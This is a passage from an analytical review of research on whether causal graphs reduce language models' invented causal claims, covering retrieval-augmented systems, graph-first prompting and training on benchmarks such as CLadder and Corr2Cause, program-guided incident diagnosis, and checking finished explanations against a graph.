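Only the hallucination score can detect an invented cause. Suppose that, for the shop, the system retrieves season → gift-buying and gift-buying → orders. The answer states both links and adds that advertising raised orders. Its causal score is 2/2, because this score measures how many of the retrieved links the answer covers. Its hallucination score is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33, because the retrieved links support two of its three claims. The system will correct the answer if the system's threshold is lower than that score.

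Khatibi and colleagues added the components one by one and measured the share of answers that a language model flagged as hallucinated.

| | Answers flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 18% | 0.68 |
| + rewriting the question | 14% | 0.74 |
| + causal graph | 12% | 0.78 |
| + rewriting the retrieved material | 8% | 0.82 |
| + correcting flagged answers | 7% | 0.86 |

The causal graph accounts for 2 of the 11 percentage points, the final correction for 1, and the two rewriting steps for the other 8. A different order might have changed these shares. The flags cover false or unsupported statements of every kind. The correction step also uses a language model to find hallucinations, so part of the improvement may be only by the standard of the system's own judge.

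Some numbers in the same table are hard to explain. It gives the baseline an average causal path length of 1.50 steps, although the baseline does not retrieve paths. It also gives the baseline a similarity of 0.55 between the original and the rewritten question, but the baseline does not rewrite questions, so the similarity should be 1.

The system's high accuracy needs similar caution. With GPT-4, it answered 94% of questions correctly on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, compared with 78% for the best alternative. But the researchers built the causal graph from the same four question collections they used for testing and do not describe excluding the test questions, so the graph may have contained some of the answers. They also measured how well the system retrieved causal material against a reference graph. GPT-4 had verified both that graph and the system's own, so the perfect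 score of 1.00 on MedMCQA may mostly show that GPT-4's judgments are consistent.

### A medical research assistant

*Causal-Enhanced AI Agents for Medical Research Screening* (Ngo and Rahgozar, 2026) reports 95% accuracy and no hallucinations for an assistant that answers questions about 234 abstracts on exercise and dementia. The assistant retrieves evidence through LightRAG, an existing graph-based system, and draws a causal graph in which every arrow is supposed to have a source. Without the abstracts, the model scored 34%.

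That comparison shows the value of having the documents. The relevant comparison for the causal graph is with LightRAG alone, which scored 94% and also had no hallucinations. The causal assistant scored only one point higher out of 100, on ten questions that each system answered once. Most of the questions are about details such as a study's sample size or the length of a programme, and only one or two call for a causal judgement. The graders did not score the causal graphs. The causal assistant's answers were also two to three times as long as LightRAG's, with almost no gain in accuracy.

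This is a null result, but the test was too small to rule out a real difference. The graphs may still help readers understand the evidence, as Ngo and Rahgozar suggest, but no doctors or researchers compared them with plain text.

### Keeping the facts the same

None of these systems isolates the effect of a causal graph, because each also changes what the model retrieves, how much it retrieves, or how often it revises the answer. A fair test would keep the facts the same and change only their form, and a few studies come closer to this.

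*Compressed Causal Reasoning* (Nwaiwu, Jongsawat and Tungkasthan, 2025) reports that retrieval from "ground-truth causal graphs" raised a compressed Llama model's accuracy on questions about interventions by only 1.7 percentage points. This result is not evidence for or against causal graphs, because the database contained no arrows. It held the benchmark's own answers, each labelled as a causal fact, and the program retrieved the three that most resembled the question.

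In *NoisyCausal*, Xu and Fu (2026) varied the graph itself. They generated short stories from artificial causal graphs with three to seven variables and asked questions about causes and interventions.

| What the prompt contains besides the story | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Graph in a structured format | 80.68% |
| Graph described in ordinary language | 78.92% |
| Only a list of the edges | 74.34% |
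| No graph | 65.32% |
| Graph with randomly rewired edges | 60.87% |

The correct arrows raised accuracy by about 15 points, and wrong arrows were worse than none, so the model used the arrows and not only the names of the variables. Format mattered much less, as describing the same graph in ordinary language lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. This suggests that a causal graph helps mainly through the information in it, which prose can also convey. The paper doesn't make clear whether the model constructed the graph, as in the main method, or was given the ground-truth graph, which the account of this experiment mentions. The experiment also measured accuracy on set questions, not how many causes the model invented.

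In *Framework for Grounding Healthcare LLMs in a Causal Knowledge Graph*, Mumtaz, Noor and Ahmed (2026) built a graph of 257 medical statements about heart disease. They counted the unsupported claims GPT-5.4 made when given the same patient scenarios with no graph, a knowledge graph of general medical relations, a causal graph, or both graphs. A claim counted as unsupported if its subject, relation and object did not appear together in the retrieved part of the graph.

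The version with both graphs had the lowest unsupported claim rate, at 11.4%, and was best at reproducing the expected causal edges, with an F1 score of 0.838. But the graphs did not improve GPT-5.4's treatment choices. It chose the right treatment most often with no graph, in 94.8% of cases.

Answers were scored against the same graph that the model had in its prompt, so copying from it would earn a good score. Without the graph, the model could lose marks for a true claim that was missing from the 257 statements. The rate therefore measures agreement with the graph rather than causal correctness. The combined version also appears to contain more information than either graph alone, so its advantage need not come from the causal arrows. Mumtaz and colleagues call the study a pilot, with 313 scored answers from one model, and do not claim that any version is definitively superior.

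The cleanest comparison of prose and graphs comes from a test without retrieval. In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) gave a model statements about which variables were correlated and asked whether a causal claim followed. The model wrongly accepted 71 claims when it first wrote its analysis as prose, and 20 when it first wrote it as a graph. In both cases it started from the same statements and had to work out the causal directions itself.

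## Does it help if the model writes out the causal graph first?

A model can also write its own causal graph from the text in its prompt, then use the graph to answer. The graph adds no new facts, because everything in it comes from the text or the model's parametric knowledge. It could still help by making the model work through the whole text before considering any particular claim. In experiments, writing the graph first has made models much better at recognising causal relations stated in a story or implied by a set of statistics. There is less evidence that it stops them from accepting or inventing false causes, and that evidence is mixed.

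### Stories with a known causal order

Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, built stories from causal graphs they had fixed in advance. They had a language model list many events, then drew some at random and linked them in a chain, such as art exhibition → wine tasting → charity fundraiser. The model then wrote one sentence for each arrow, which had to make clear that the second event would not have happened without the first. As a check, researchers who had not seen the graphs read 100 of the roughly 2,500 stories and recovered the right order for 98% of them.

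Some stories presented the causes in order, and others presented the same causes in reverse. One reversed story began with the wine tasting that made the fundraiser possible, then went back to the exhibition, whose sophisticated audience was the reason the tasting took place.

Yamin and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B whether one event in a story caused another, directly or indirectly, and compared five methods.

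| Method | What happens |
|---|---|
| Direct | The model reads the story and answers yes or no |
| Step by step | The model writes out its reasoning before answering |
| Worked examples | The model first sees short stories with solved questions |
| Graph only | The model writes a graph of the story, and the researchers read the answer off the graph |
| Story and graph | The model writes the graph, then answers with both the story and the graph in its prompt |

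The graph-only method takes the answer from the model's graph instead of asking the model for it. The answer is yes if the graph places the supposed cause before the effect.

When stories told events in causal order, GPT-4o did very well even when it answered directly. When stories told events backward, it did much worse, whether it answered directly, reasoned step by step or saw worked examples, and its accuracy tended to fall further as the stories grew longer. It often mistook the event mentioned first for the cause, as Llama 2 did after Joshi and colleagues trained it on sentences with a fixed word order. But GPT-4o's causal graphs were as accurate for backward stories as for forward ones, so its direct answers often contradicted its own graph.

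The graph's advantage disappeared when GPT-4o had both the story and its graph in the prompt. Yamin and colleagues suspect that building the graph makes the model consider the whole story, and that seeing the story again lets it rely on the order in which events are mentioned. A chatbot that draws a graph and then answers still has the source text in its context, so a developer would have to take the answer from the graph alone to get the benefit.

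### Stories that contradict common knowledge

Yamin and colleagues also wrote stories in which events had the opposite of their usual effects. In one, a stressful job causes a woman to lose sleep, and the lack of sleep makes her unusually cheerful, which improves her thinking. The correct answer to "Did the job lead to happiness?" is yes, because the question is about the story. These stories described events in causal order, so the order of mention could not explain any errors. GPT-4o again did poorly when it answered from the story, but its graphs were about as accurate as those it produced for stories that agreed with common knowledge.

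To make the stories more realistic, the researchers took chains of events from CauseNet, a collection of causal claims from Wikipedia and other web pages. A language model wrote the sentences for one set of stories, and the other set used the original sentences from the web. The researchers counted a pair of events as conflicting with the model's knowledge if the model, without seeing the story, answered that the first event does not typically affect the second and that such an effect would be unusual. About 5% of the relations conflicted in this way, including one between streambank erosion and higher prices. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy.

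| Sentences | Pair | Direct | Step by step | Read off the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | No conflict | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Written by a model | Conflict | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| From the web | No conflict | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| From the web | Conflict | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, gave worse direct answers for the conflicting pairs (61.4% and 48.8%), but its graphs were almost as accurate as GPT-4o's (98.2% and 93.2%).

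These gains are large, but they don't show that models invent fewer causes. Each conflicting pair has a causal path in the story, so a wrong answer means the model denied a cause that the story supports.

The prompt for extracting the graph also made the task easier. For the CauseNet stories, it listed all the events and required the model to arrange them all in a single chain. The model only had to find the order, so it could not make the mistake behind the wrong direct answers, which was to report that two events were unrelated. If a story contained an irrelevant event, the same prompt would force the model to invent a cause or an effect for it.

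Some of the direct answers counted as wrong may also be defensible, because the web stories join sentences from unrelated pages. One story begins with the general remark that higher prices reduce demand and continues with a sentence that attributes lower prices for farm exports to reduced demand and to competition for soybeans and corn. According to the reference graph, higher prices caused lower prices, a conclusion that a careful reader might refuse to draw.

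Extracting the graph did not significantly improve GPT-4o's accuracy on stories with forks and colliders, such as one in which heavy rain causes both a power cut and flooded streets, which together cause a traffic jam. The model also did somewhat worse on these stories than on simple chains. Most real explanations involve several causes and effects, so the results for chains probably overstate how much the method would help with them.

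The three models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on newer ones, which may make fewer of these errors. Xu and Fu tested a harder form of extraction, in which the model had to find the variables as well as the arrows in 1,000 of their stories. GPT-4's graphs had an edge F1 score above 85% on clean text and stayed accurate under moderate noise, while Llama's were much worse.

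### Writing down what the data leave open

The stories include the causes, but a table of figures does not, and several causal graphs may fit it equally well. A model that writes down only one of them is guessing, and is likely to treat the guess as fact afterwards. A completed partially directed acyclic graph (CPDAG) avoids this by summarising all the graphs that fit. It has an arrow where the direction is the same in all of those graphs, and a plain line where the direction varies. If nothing connects two variables, none of the graphs contains a direct effect of one on the other.

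Take the shop's season, advertising and orders. Suppose that every pair of these variables is associated, but that advertising and orders become independent once the season is held fixed. Suppose also that no other variable is involved, and that the independence comes from a missing arrow rather than from effects that happen to cancel out. The CPDAG then follows in three steps:

1. Draw a line between every pair of variables, then remove the line between advertising and orders. If one directly affected the other, they would remain associated when the season was held fixed. This leaves advertising — season — orders.
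2. Check whether the season is a collider. It is not, because holding a collider fixed creates an association, and here it removes one.
3. List the graphs that remain: advertising → season → orders, advertising ← season ← orders, and advertising ← season → orders.

Both lines stay undirected because each points one way in some of these graphs and the other way in the rest. The season affects orders in two of the three graphs, so the statistics do not establish that effect, although common sense does. Advertising affects orders in only one. The only claim true in all three is that neither advertising nor orders directly affects the other.

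Other statistics can determine the direction. Suppose advertising and rain are independent, both are associated with orders, and advertising and rain become associated when orders are held fixed. Under the same assumptions, only advertising → orders ← rain fits. Both arrows appear in the CPDAG, so the claim that advertising affects orders does follow from the data.

The graphs Sun and colleagues compared with prose were CPDAGs. Their questions come from the Corr2Cause benchmark, where the correct answer is yes only if the causal claim holds in every graph that fits the stated correlations and independencies. The model first fills in a form with the connected pairs, colliders, arrows and undirected lines. It then gets the completed form back and checks the claim against it. Its instructions describe the PC algorithm, a standard procedure that includes the steps above, but the model carries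 out every step itself.

The form raised the average accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, from 93.55% to 95.81% over three runs. In the comparison runs, the model also had instructions for the PC algorithm but answered directly, without the form. High accuracy is easy to reach here because the correct answer is no for 982 of the 1,162 questions, so a model that always answered no would score 84.5%. The published precision and recall imply these error counts over the three runs.

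| | Direct answer | CPDAG first |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims rejected (of 540) | 153 | 73 |
| Unsupported claims accepted (of 2,946) | 72 | 73 |

Writing the graph halved the number of missed relations, but the model still accepted just as many unsupported claims. In the run that compared graphs with prose, the model accepted 20 unsupported claims after writing a graph, 71 after writing a prose analysis, and 27 when it answered directly. Most of the difference between graphs and prose therefore arose because the prose analysis led the model to accept more unsupported claims.

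The results were better on larger problems. In three small tests with seven or eight variables, the same model accepted 52 of 448 unsupported claims when it answered directly. When it wrote the CPDAG first, it accepted 14 and also recognised far more of the valid claims. Sun and colleagues ran each test only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

On the standard test, 75.9% of the models' graphs matched the correct CPDAG exactly and 18.4% were inconsistent. An inconsistent graph might, for example, contain contradictory entries or lines that cannot be turned into arrows without creating a cycle or a new collider. On questions with renamed variables, 20.7% of the graphs were inconsistent. On the standard test, the models answered correctly in 97.2% of cases with an exact graph, 93.9% with a consistent but inexact one and 91.1% with an inconsistent one. Question difficulty may explain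 part of this gap, since a hard question makes errors more likely in both the graph and the answer.

Swapping the graphs gives more direct evidence that they affect the answers. For 192 questions, the researchers hid the statistics and gave the model a different valid CPDAG that implied the opposite answer. The model's answer changed in 90.1% of cases, compared with 1.0% when only the order of the entries changed. When the statistics were visible again, the answer followed the swapped graph in only 28.1%. As with the backward stories, the model relied less on the graph when it could see the source. Relying less on the graph brought errors back in the stories, but here it helped the model avoid following a graph that did not fit the statistics.

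Most of the remaining errors came from building the graph. On 128 questions, giving the model the correct CPDAG raised its accuracy from 92.97% to 96.88%. The entire gain came from six questions for which the model had failed to produce a usable graph.

The method also depends heavily on the instructions. Without the explanation of the PC algorithm, the F1 score fell from 86.4% to 36.2%, although the model still had to write a causal analysis. These results don't suggest that simply telling a model to draw a causal graph first would help much. Models that already did well gained less from the method. GPT-5.4-mini's F1 score rose from 85.4% to 88.6%, and Gemma-4-31B's rose from 85.4% to 87.4%.

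A graph also has to suit the question. In a test on family relationships, two GPT-5.6 models answered 18% and 22% of questions correctly from graphs they had written, compared with 71% and 55% from prose. Even with correct graphs, they reached only 34%, because they had trouble combining relations such as "mother of" and "brother of" into a new one.

### Prompting and training on CLadder

CLadder, which Jin and colleagues released in 2023, is one of the most widely used tests of formal causal reasoning. A program generates its yes-or-no questions from causal graphs and probabilities, so it can also compute the correct answers. The questions cover associations, interventions and counterfactuals (what would have happened under different circumstances).

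In one question, a husband influences both his wife and an alarm clock, and the wife also influences the clock. The text lists these causal links and the probability that the alarm rings.

| | Wife does not set the alarm | Wife sets the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Husband does not set the alarm | 8% | 54% |
| Husband sets the alarm | 41% | 86% |

The wife sets the alarm 74% of the time when the husband does not. The question is whether the husband makes the alarm more likely to ring if his influence through his wife is disregarded. To find out, the model has to keep the wife's behaviour as it is when the husband does nothing, and change only the husband's:

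0.74 × (0.86 − 0.54) + 0.26 × (0.41 − 0.08) = 0.32

The effect is positive, so the answer is yes.

Prompting small models to write the graph first has not reliably helped them answer intervention questions. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) had five open-weight models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters list the graph's edges, write down the intervention and then answer. The models' average accuracy on these questions fell from 62.6% to 57.2%. Two models improved slightly, while the other three lost 10 to 13 percentage points.

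Training a model to write the graph first works better. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) developed CDCR-SFT, which trains a model to write a causal graph, reason over it in words and then answer. To create the training examples, they gave CLadder questions and their formal solutions to DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, which wrote out the graph, the reasoning and the answer. They kept 6,357 examples with correct answers and expanded the set to 25,368 by reordering the nodes and edges. They then trained four small models and tested them on 1,906 other CLadder questions.

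| Model | Best prompting method | Trained on answers only | Trained on graphs, reasoning and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.88% | 87.25% | 95.33% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 74.29% | 74.87% | 92.44% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 52.26% | 69.57% | 72.51% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.60% | 67.58% | 92.76% |

Llama scored 95.33%, slightly above the human score of 94.8% that Li and colleagues cite. But training on the questions and answers alone produced about 14 of its 22 points of improvement. The remaining 8 points can't be attributed to the graph alone, because the answer-only version also lacked the written reasoning. A version with reasoning but no graph would have separated the two effects.

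A model may score highly without the graph. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) trained four small models, including the same Llama model, on CLadder answers without graphs or reasoning. With 16,000 training examples, all four scored above 94%. Their test was probably easier than that of Li and colleagues, who used the identifiers of CLadder's stories and graphs to keep training and test questions separate.

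CLadder's questions also contain shortcuts. A model can answer many questions about the effect of a treatment by comparing the first two percentages and checking whether the question is about an increase or a decrease. Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical model made of many decision trees, on features such as the length of the question and the presence of certain words. It reached 87% without representing a causal graph.

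When Clarke and colleagues also removed the description of the graph and the background conditions from the questions, the accuracy of five leading language models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The researchers think the models most likely learned CLadder's shortcuts from copies of the benchmark in their training data. The models could also have inferred much of the graph from the percentages, as in the alarm question. But they still scored 11 to 21 points above chance when the percentages needed for the answer were missing too, which no correct calculation could have achieved.

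Leading models now match the trained Llama model without special training. GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% on a fresh set of CLadder questions when it reasoned before answering. On CounterBench, a set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names, it scored 50.3%, about the same as guessing. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the skill does not carry over. However, every commercial model they tested, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on CounterBench, while the random forest reached 79.1%. A problem with the wording of the questions or the prompt could also explain such uniform results from very different models.

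### Do these benchmarks measure invented causes?

A high CLadder score is weak evidence that a model won't invent causes when it explains something freely. Each question gives the model the supposed cause and effect, the arrows and the numbers, and the model only has to answer yes or no. Okumura points out that such tests measure how accurately a model makes an inference when it has all the information it needs. A shopkeeper who asks why orders rose supplies no arrows and may not have recorded the confounder, so a model that does the alarm calculation perfectly could still credit the advertising.

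Li and colleagues also tested their models on HaluEval, a benchmark of hallucination in dialogue, question answering and summaries. It pairs each factual text with one that contains false or unverifiable information, and the model has to identify the hallucinated ones. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Model | Best prompting method | Trained on answers only | Trained on graphs, reasoning and answers |
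|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.73% | 44.97% | 54.93% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.33% | 43.67% | 48.53% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 47.00% | 42.10% | 50.40% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.87% | 49.10% | 51.73% |

The abstract reports a 10% improvement, but the gain over the best prompting method was only 0.2 to 4.9 percentage points. After the training, three of the four models still scored within two percentage points of chance. The hallucinations in HaluEval can be of any kind, including wrong names and dates, and the models judge existing texts instead of writing their own. So even a large gain would not have shown that the models invented fewer causes in their explanations.

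WIQA, the remaining benchmark in the study, could have come closer to testing whether a model invents causal relations. Its questions are about how a change to one part of a process, such as DNA replication, affects another part, and the possible answers are "more", "less" and "no effect". A model that chose "more" or "less" when the correct answer was "no effect" would have been inventing a causal relation, but Li and colleagues left those questions out because they considered them a poor test of causal reasoning. On the 212 questions they kept, Llama's accuracy rose from 52.36% to 55.66%. This increase is smaller than the margin of error they give for a sample of this size, which is 7 percentage points.

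## Does it help if a program, not the model, reasons over the graph?

In the methods described so far, a model reads or writes a causal graph but can still state any cause in its answer. Alternatively, an ordinary program can decide which causes may appear, leaving the model only the tasks that need language, such as reading logs or wording the report. In experiments on failing computer systems, this has made diagnoses much more accurate and consistent, but the experiments do not show how much of the improvement comes from the graph. Even a program that applies its rules perfectly will reach a false conclusion if the model gives it a wrong label or arrow.

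### Explanations over Graphs

Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, present a system for root cause analysis called Explanations over Graphs (EoG). Its graph shows which services in a computer system depend on which others. A program called the controller moves through the graph, and the model examines one service at a time:

1. The controller lists the services that have raised an alert.
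2. It takes a service from the list and collects its logs and measurements, the names of its immediate neighbours and any messages from them.
3. The model labels the service as healthy, as a symptom (it is failing because of a fault elsewhere) or as an origin (something changed there that explains the failure). If the evidence is inconclusive, the model defers. It also states which service's trouble explains which, and can suggest services to examine next.
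4. If the model's assessment has changed, the controller sends the new one to the neighbours and puts them back on the list.
5. When the list is empty or the budget of steps runs out, the controller collects the origins and drops any that lies downstream of another origin. The rest are the root causes, and the model writes a report on them.

If a service's label keeps flipping, the controller sets it to "defer" so that the process can end.

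Jha and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an online shop in which a frontend calls a gateway, which calls a processor, which calls a database. The graph lacks the link between gateway and processor because nobody registered it. During a flash sale, the extra traffic grows at each step until the database runs out of memory. The failure then spreads back up the chain, and the gateway raises an alert.

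| Step | Service | What the model sees | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gateway | Failed calls to the processor | Symptom |
| 2 | Processor | Timeouts when calling the database | Symptom |
| 3 | Database | Out of memory | Origin |
| 4 | Database | Requests 30% above normal | Symptom |
| 5 | Processor | 25% more requests from the gateway | Symptom |
| 6 | Gateway | 20% more requests from the frontend | Symptom |
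| 7 | Frontend | A flash sale that started the extra traffic | Origin |

If the investigation had ended at step 3, it would have identified the database as the cause. Engineers would have restarted it, and its memory would have filled up again. The return visits in steps 4 to 6 correct this by checking whether each service's problem came from its neighbour's traffic. The missing link did no harm either, because at step 1 the model found calls from the gateway to the processor in the records and added the link.

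This freedom also limits what the program can guarantee. The controller accepts every link the model states without testing it, so the model can add false links or mistake a symptom for an origin. If no service is identified as an origin, the model is instructed to give its "most educated guess" in the report, although the system is supposed to signal its uncertainty. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that the controller makes the search systematic but does not ensure that individual judgements are correct.

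### The sevenfold gain

Jha and colleagues tested EoG on 35 incidents from ITBench, a benchmark of faults in computer systems, and ran each incident three times. The baseline was a ReAct agent, in which the model itself decides after each step what to look at next. The table shows the majority-vote F1 score for naming the faulty component, so a system gets credit only if it succeeds in at least two of the three runs.

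| Model | ReAct agent | EoG | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.7 | 79.4 | 13.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.6 | 86.1 | 10.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6 | 83.0 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.3 | 92.1 | 1.2 |

The paper reports a sevenfold average gain, but this is the mean of the four ratios, and the two with very low baselines account for most of it. The average score rose from 29.3 to 85.2, a little less than threefold. The improvement was smallest for Gemini 3 Flash, which already did well as a ReAct agent, so the strongest current models may also gain less.

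The ReAct agent could read the same dependency graph that EoG used, so comparing the two does not show the graph's value. The agent also had more tools than EoG, including the ability to write its own analysis programs. Many of its failures came from not following the links from an alert to the faulty component.

Two further experiments help show where the gain comes from. In the first, the ReAct agent received EoG's algorithm as written instructions and had to carry it out without the controller. GPT-5.1 found the faulty component in at least one of three runs for 40.0% of incidents, but in most runs for only 2.9%. The second experiment kept the controller but removed the messages between neighbours. GPT-5.1 still found the faulty component in most runs for 82.9% of incidents, compared with 88.6% for the full system. Most of the gain therefore comes from having a program direct the search,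 and the messages add a smaller amount. No experiment removed the graph or shuffled its links, so the graph's own contribution is unknown.

### The same benchmark without hints

A high score on ITBench may also depend on hints in the prompt. In *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents*, Kuvshinova and Jin (2026) tested this on their own system, which also uses a program to move through a graph and a model to judge each node. (Kubernetes is software for running applications across many computers.) Kuvshinova and Jin removed the normal prompt's advice on particular kinds of fault that occur in the benchmark, then repeated the test on 19 incidents.

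| | Earlier version, with hints | New version, with hints | New version, without hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root-cause F1 | 0.684 | 0.947 | 0.696 |
| Chain from cause to symptoms | 0.409 | 0.450 | 0.288 |
| Locating the first affected service | 0.526 | 0.526 | 0.368 |

Without the hints, nearly all of the improvement in root-cause F1 disappeared. The remaining difference of 0.012 is less than a single incident can change the score, and each version ran only once. The causal-chain score, which is closest to measuring an explanation, fell well below the earlier version's. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the new version, because the earlier one kept its hints and might also have done worse without them.

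The new version kept one clear advantage. With or without hints, it solved all five incidents in which a testing tool called ChaosMesh had caused the fault, while the earlier version solved none. But the correct answer in these incidents is the injected fault itself, which is already a node in the graph, and a real outage has no such node. In an exploratory run that hid these nodes, the system located the first affected service in 8 of 12 incidents.

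Kuvshinova and Jin also describe a trial on a running system in which the safeguards failed. Before accepting a root cause, their program checks that the evidence does not come after the first alert, that the cited signal exists, and that different kinds of measurement agree. In this trial, a broken connection had silently stopped the call records, and the model mistook a valid network address for a wrong one. The validation stage accepted the wrong service as the cause when the right one had not yet been checked.

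EoG's prompts also contain diagnostic advice, such as to suspect a traffic surge when an unchanged service runs out of memory. This advice is sound in general, but it also fits some of the benchmark's incidents, and Jha and colleagues did not report a test without it.

### Diagnosis without a model

*EvoCause* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes no model calls during diagnosis. It is designed for telecommunication networks, where a single fault can set off many alarms. Its graph has an arrow from one type of alarm to another if the first may trigger the second. When an incident occurs, a program keeps only the alarms that went off and identifies as root causes those with no arrow from any of the others.

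The model only helps build the graph beforehand. A statistical procedure draws a first graph from old alarm records. The model then compares the graph's diagnoses with those of human experts and proposes arrows to add, remove or reverse. A program rejects edits that name unknown alarms or create a cycle. It scores each resulting graph on incidents that experts have diagnosed and keeps the best one.

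Zan and colleagues tested the method on 10,922 incidents from a network in Jakarta and set aside a fifth of them for the final test. One of the first graphs, drawn with the PC algorithm, had an F1 score of 65.2% in naming root causes, below the 71.7% of a random ordering of the alarms. After the model edited the graph, the score rose to 92.6%. When the researchers replaced the alarm names with anonymous codes, the score was still 86.5%, so most of the gain came from the experts' diagnoses rather than the model's prior knowledge of the alarms.

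These diagnoses can be right even if the arrows are wrong. Suppose a network port fails, which sets off alarms for the port, a link and a session, and the expert names the port as the root cause. Two graphs fit this diagnosis:

- port → link → session
- port → link and port → session

The port is the root cause in both graphs, but only the first graph shows the link failure bringing down the session. If only the link and session alarms go off in a later incident, the root cause is the link under the first graph, but both the link and the session under the second.

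Tests on artificial networks, for which the true graph is known, confirm that the diagnosis of root causes can improve much more than the graph behind it. EvoCause started from graphs drawn by another procedure, NOTEARS, and raised the F1 score for root causes from 30.0% to 55.1%, but the score for the arrows only from 34.4% to 37.9%. Zan and colleagues write that their checks ensure "structural feasibility, not causal correctness". An engineer can trace each diagnosis back to particular arrows, but cannot assume that all of these arrows are established causes.

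### Leaving more to the model

GALA+, which Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) present in *GALA*, uses the graph mainly to limit which components the model examines. Statistical programs first use measurements and records of calls between services to rank the components likely to be faulty, and a model merges their rankings. The model then investigates the top six candidates. If its confidence in a candidate is below 0.6, it also examines that candidate's neighbours in the graph, two at a time. Finally, it weighs all the findings, settles the ranking and writes a report.

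GALA+ ranked the right component first for 74.4% of 90 injected faults in one test application and 73.3% of 90 in another. The best earlier system based on a language model achieved 48.4% and 47.8%. The best purely statistical methods, which use no language model, reached 66.7% on both, so GALA+ outperformed them by only seven or eight percentage points.

Giving a program more control did not help here. When Tian and colleagues used a fixed formula instead of the model to merge the first rankings, accuracy on the first application fell from 74.4% to 63.3%. It fell by the same amount when they instead replaced the model's final weighing of the evidence with a simple rule. Taking a decision away from the model can therefore lose useful judgement, although a better program than these simple rules might do as well as the model.

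An answer counted as correct if it named the right component, even if the explanation was wrong. Tian and colleagues therefore also graded the reports, in part on whether concrete evidence supported each step. For the first application, one model judge gave GALA+ an average of 1.8 out of 5 on this criterion, another gave it 5.0, and human engineers gave it 4.2. They attribute the gap between the two models' scores to how strictly each model required exact quotations from the logs, and they consider grounding such reports in evidence an open problem.

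### Adding up causal paths

A program can also calculate an answer from the arrows themselves. Lan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-Audit*, apply this idea to questions about whether one change makes an outcome more or less likely. The model proposes a graph from its parametric knowledge and marks each arrow as + if the cause increases the effect or − if it decreases it. It then judges its own arrows, giving each a score between 0 and 1. The program multiplies along each path:

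effect of a path = product of the signs of its arrows

weight of a path = product of the scores of its arrows

It reduces the weight if the path contains arrows that the model added only to close a gap. It also discards paths that contradict the question or whose arrows score too low. With W⁺ as the total weight of the remaining positive paths and W⁻ as that of the negative ones, the confidence is approximately

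|W⁺ − W⁻| / (W⁺ + W⁻) × log(1 + number of paths).

If two negative paths and one positive path have equal weight, the graph's answer is "less", with a confidence of 1/3 × log 4, or about 0.46. The program uses this answer if the confidence exceeds a threshold or if the model agrees after seeing the paths. Otherwise it uses the model's answer, so the model decides the cases where the graph helps least.

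On questions about natural processes from WIQA, Llama-3.1-8B reached 67.9% accuracy with this method, compared with 56.1% when it answered directly and 55.7% after Li and colleagues' graph training. These figures count the best of several attempts. They are also weak evidence about invented causes, because Lan and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, left out the questions whose correct answer was "no effect".

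In the paper's own example, the program calculates correctly and reaches the right answer, but some of the arrows it uses are wrong. The question is whether the absence of new fatigue and aches makes Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, more or less likely, and the program correctly answers "less". On one of its two negative paths, a lack of symptoms worsens the patient's overall health, and better health makes Chagas disease more likely. Both effects are backwards, so the errors cancel out. The other negative path includes the claim that a higher probability of infection makes the disease less likely. The model had given the arrows scores of roughly 0.9 to 1.0.

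The question itself also confuses association with intervention. Lan and colleagues took the answers to their medical questions from associations in patient records, which they acknowledge are not established causal effects. The absence of symptoms is evidence against an infection, but it does not prevent one.

### Checking claims after the model has written them

The systems above control how a diagnosis is made. A program can also check a finished explanation against a graph. This is useful because a model may make mistakes even when its only task is to put the graph into words. *iTAG* (2026) reports that text written directly by a model reads more naturally than text from other automatic methods, but commonly omits relations or adds false ones.

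The check uses the same steps as counting unsupported claims, but then acts on the result. In outline:

```
check(text, graph, attempts):
    problems = empty list
    for each causal claim in text:
        cause  = matching variable in graph
        effect = matching variable in graph
        if cause or effect has no match:
            hedge the claim
        else if no forward path leads from cause to effect:
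            add the claim to problems

    if problems is empty:
        return text
    if attempts > 0:
        new_text = model rewrites text, given problems
        return check(new_text, graph, attempts - 1)
    delete the claims in problems
    return text
```

A claim of a direct effect needs a stricter test, for an edge instead of a path.

Suppose the model writes that the holidays raised the shop's orders, that a newspaper article attracted customers, and that advertising raised orders. The program keeps the first claim because the graph has a path from the season through gift-buying to orders. The graph has no variable for the article, so the program hedges that claim, for example by adding that the available evidence does not cover it. It sends the claim about advertising back to the model to rewrite, then checks the new text, which may contain new errors. If every rewrite still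 makes the claim, the program deletes it.

Each remedy has a drawback. Deletion can lower coverage and leave gaps in the argument. Rewriting takes more time and may also remove correct claims. Hedging is suitable only where the graph doesn't settle the question. If a complete graph has no path from advertising to orders, "advertising may have raised orders" still contradicts it.

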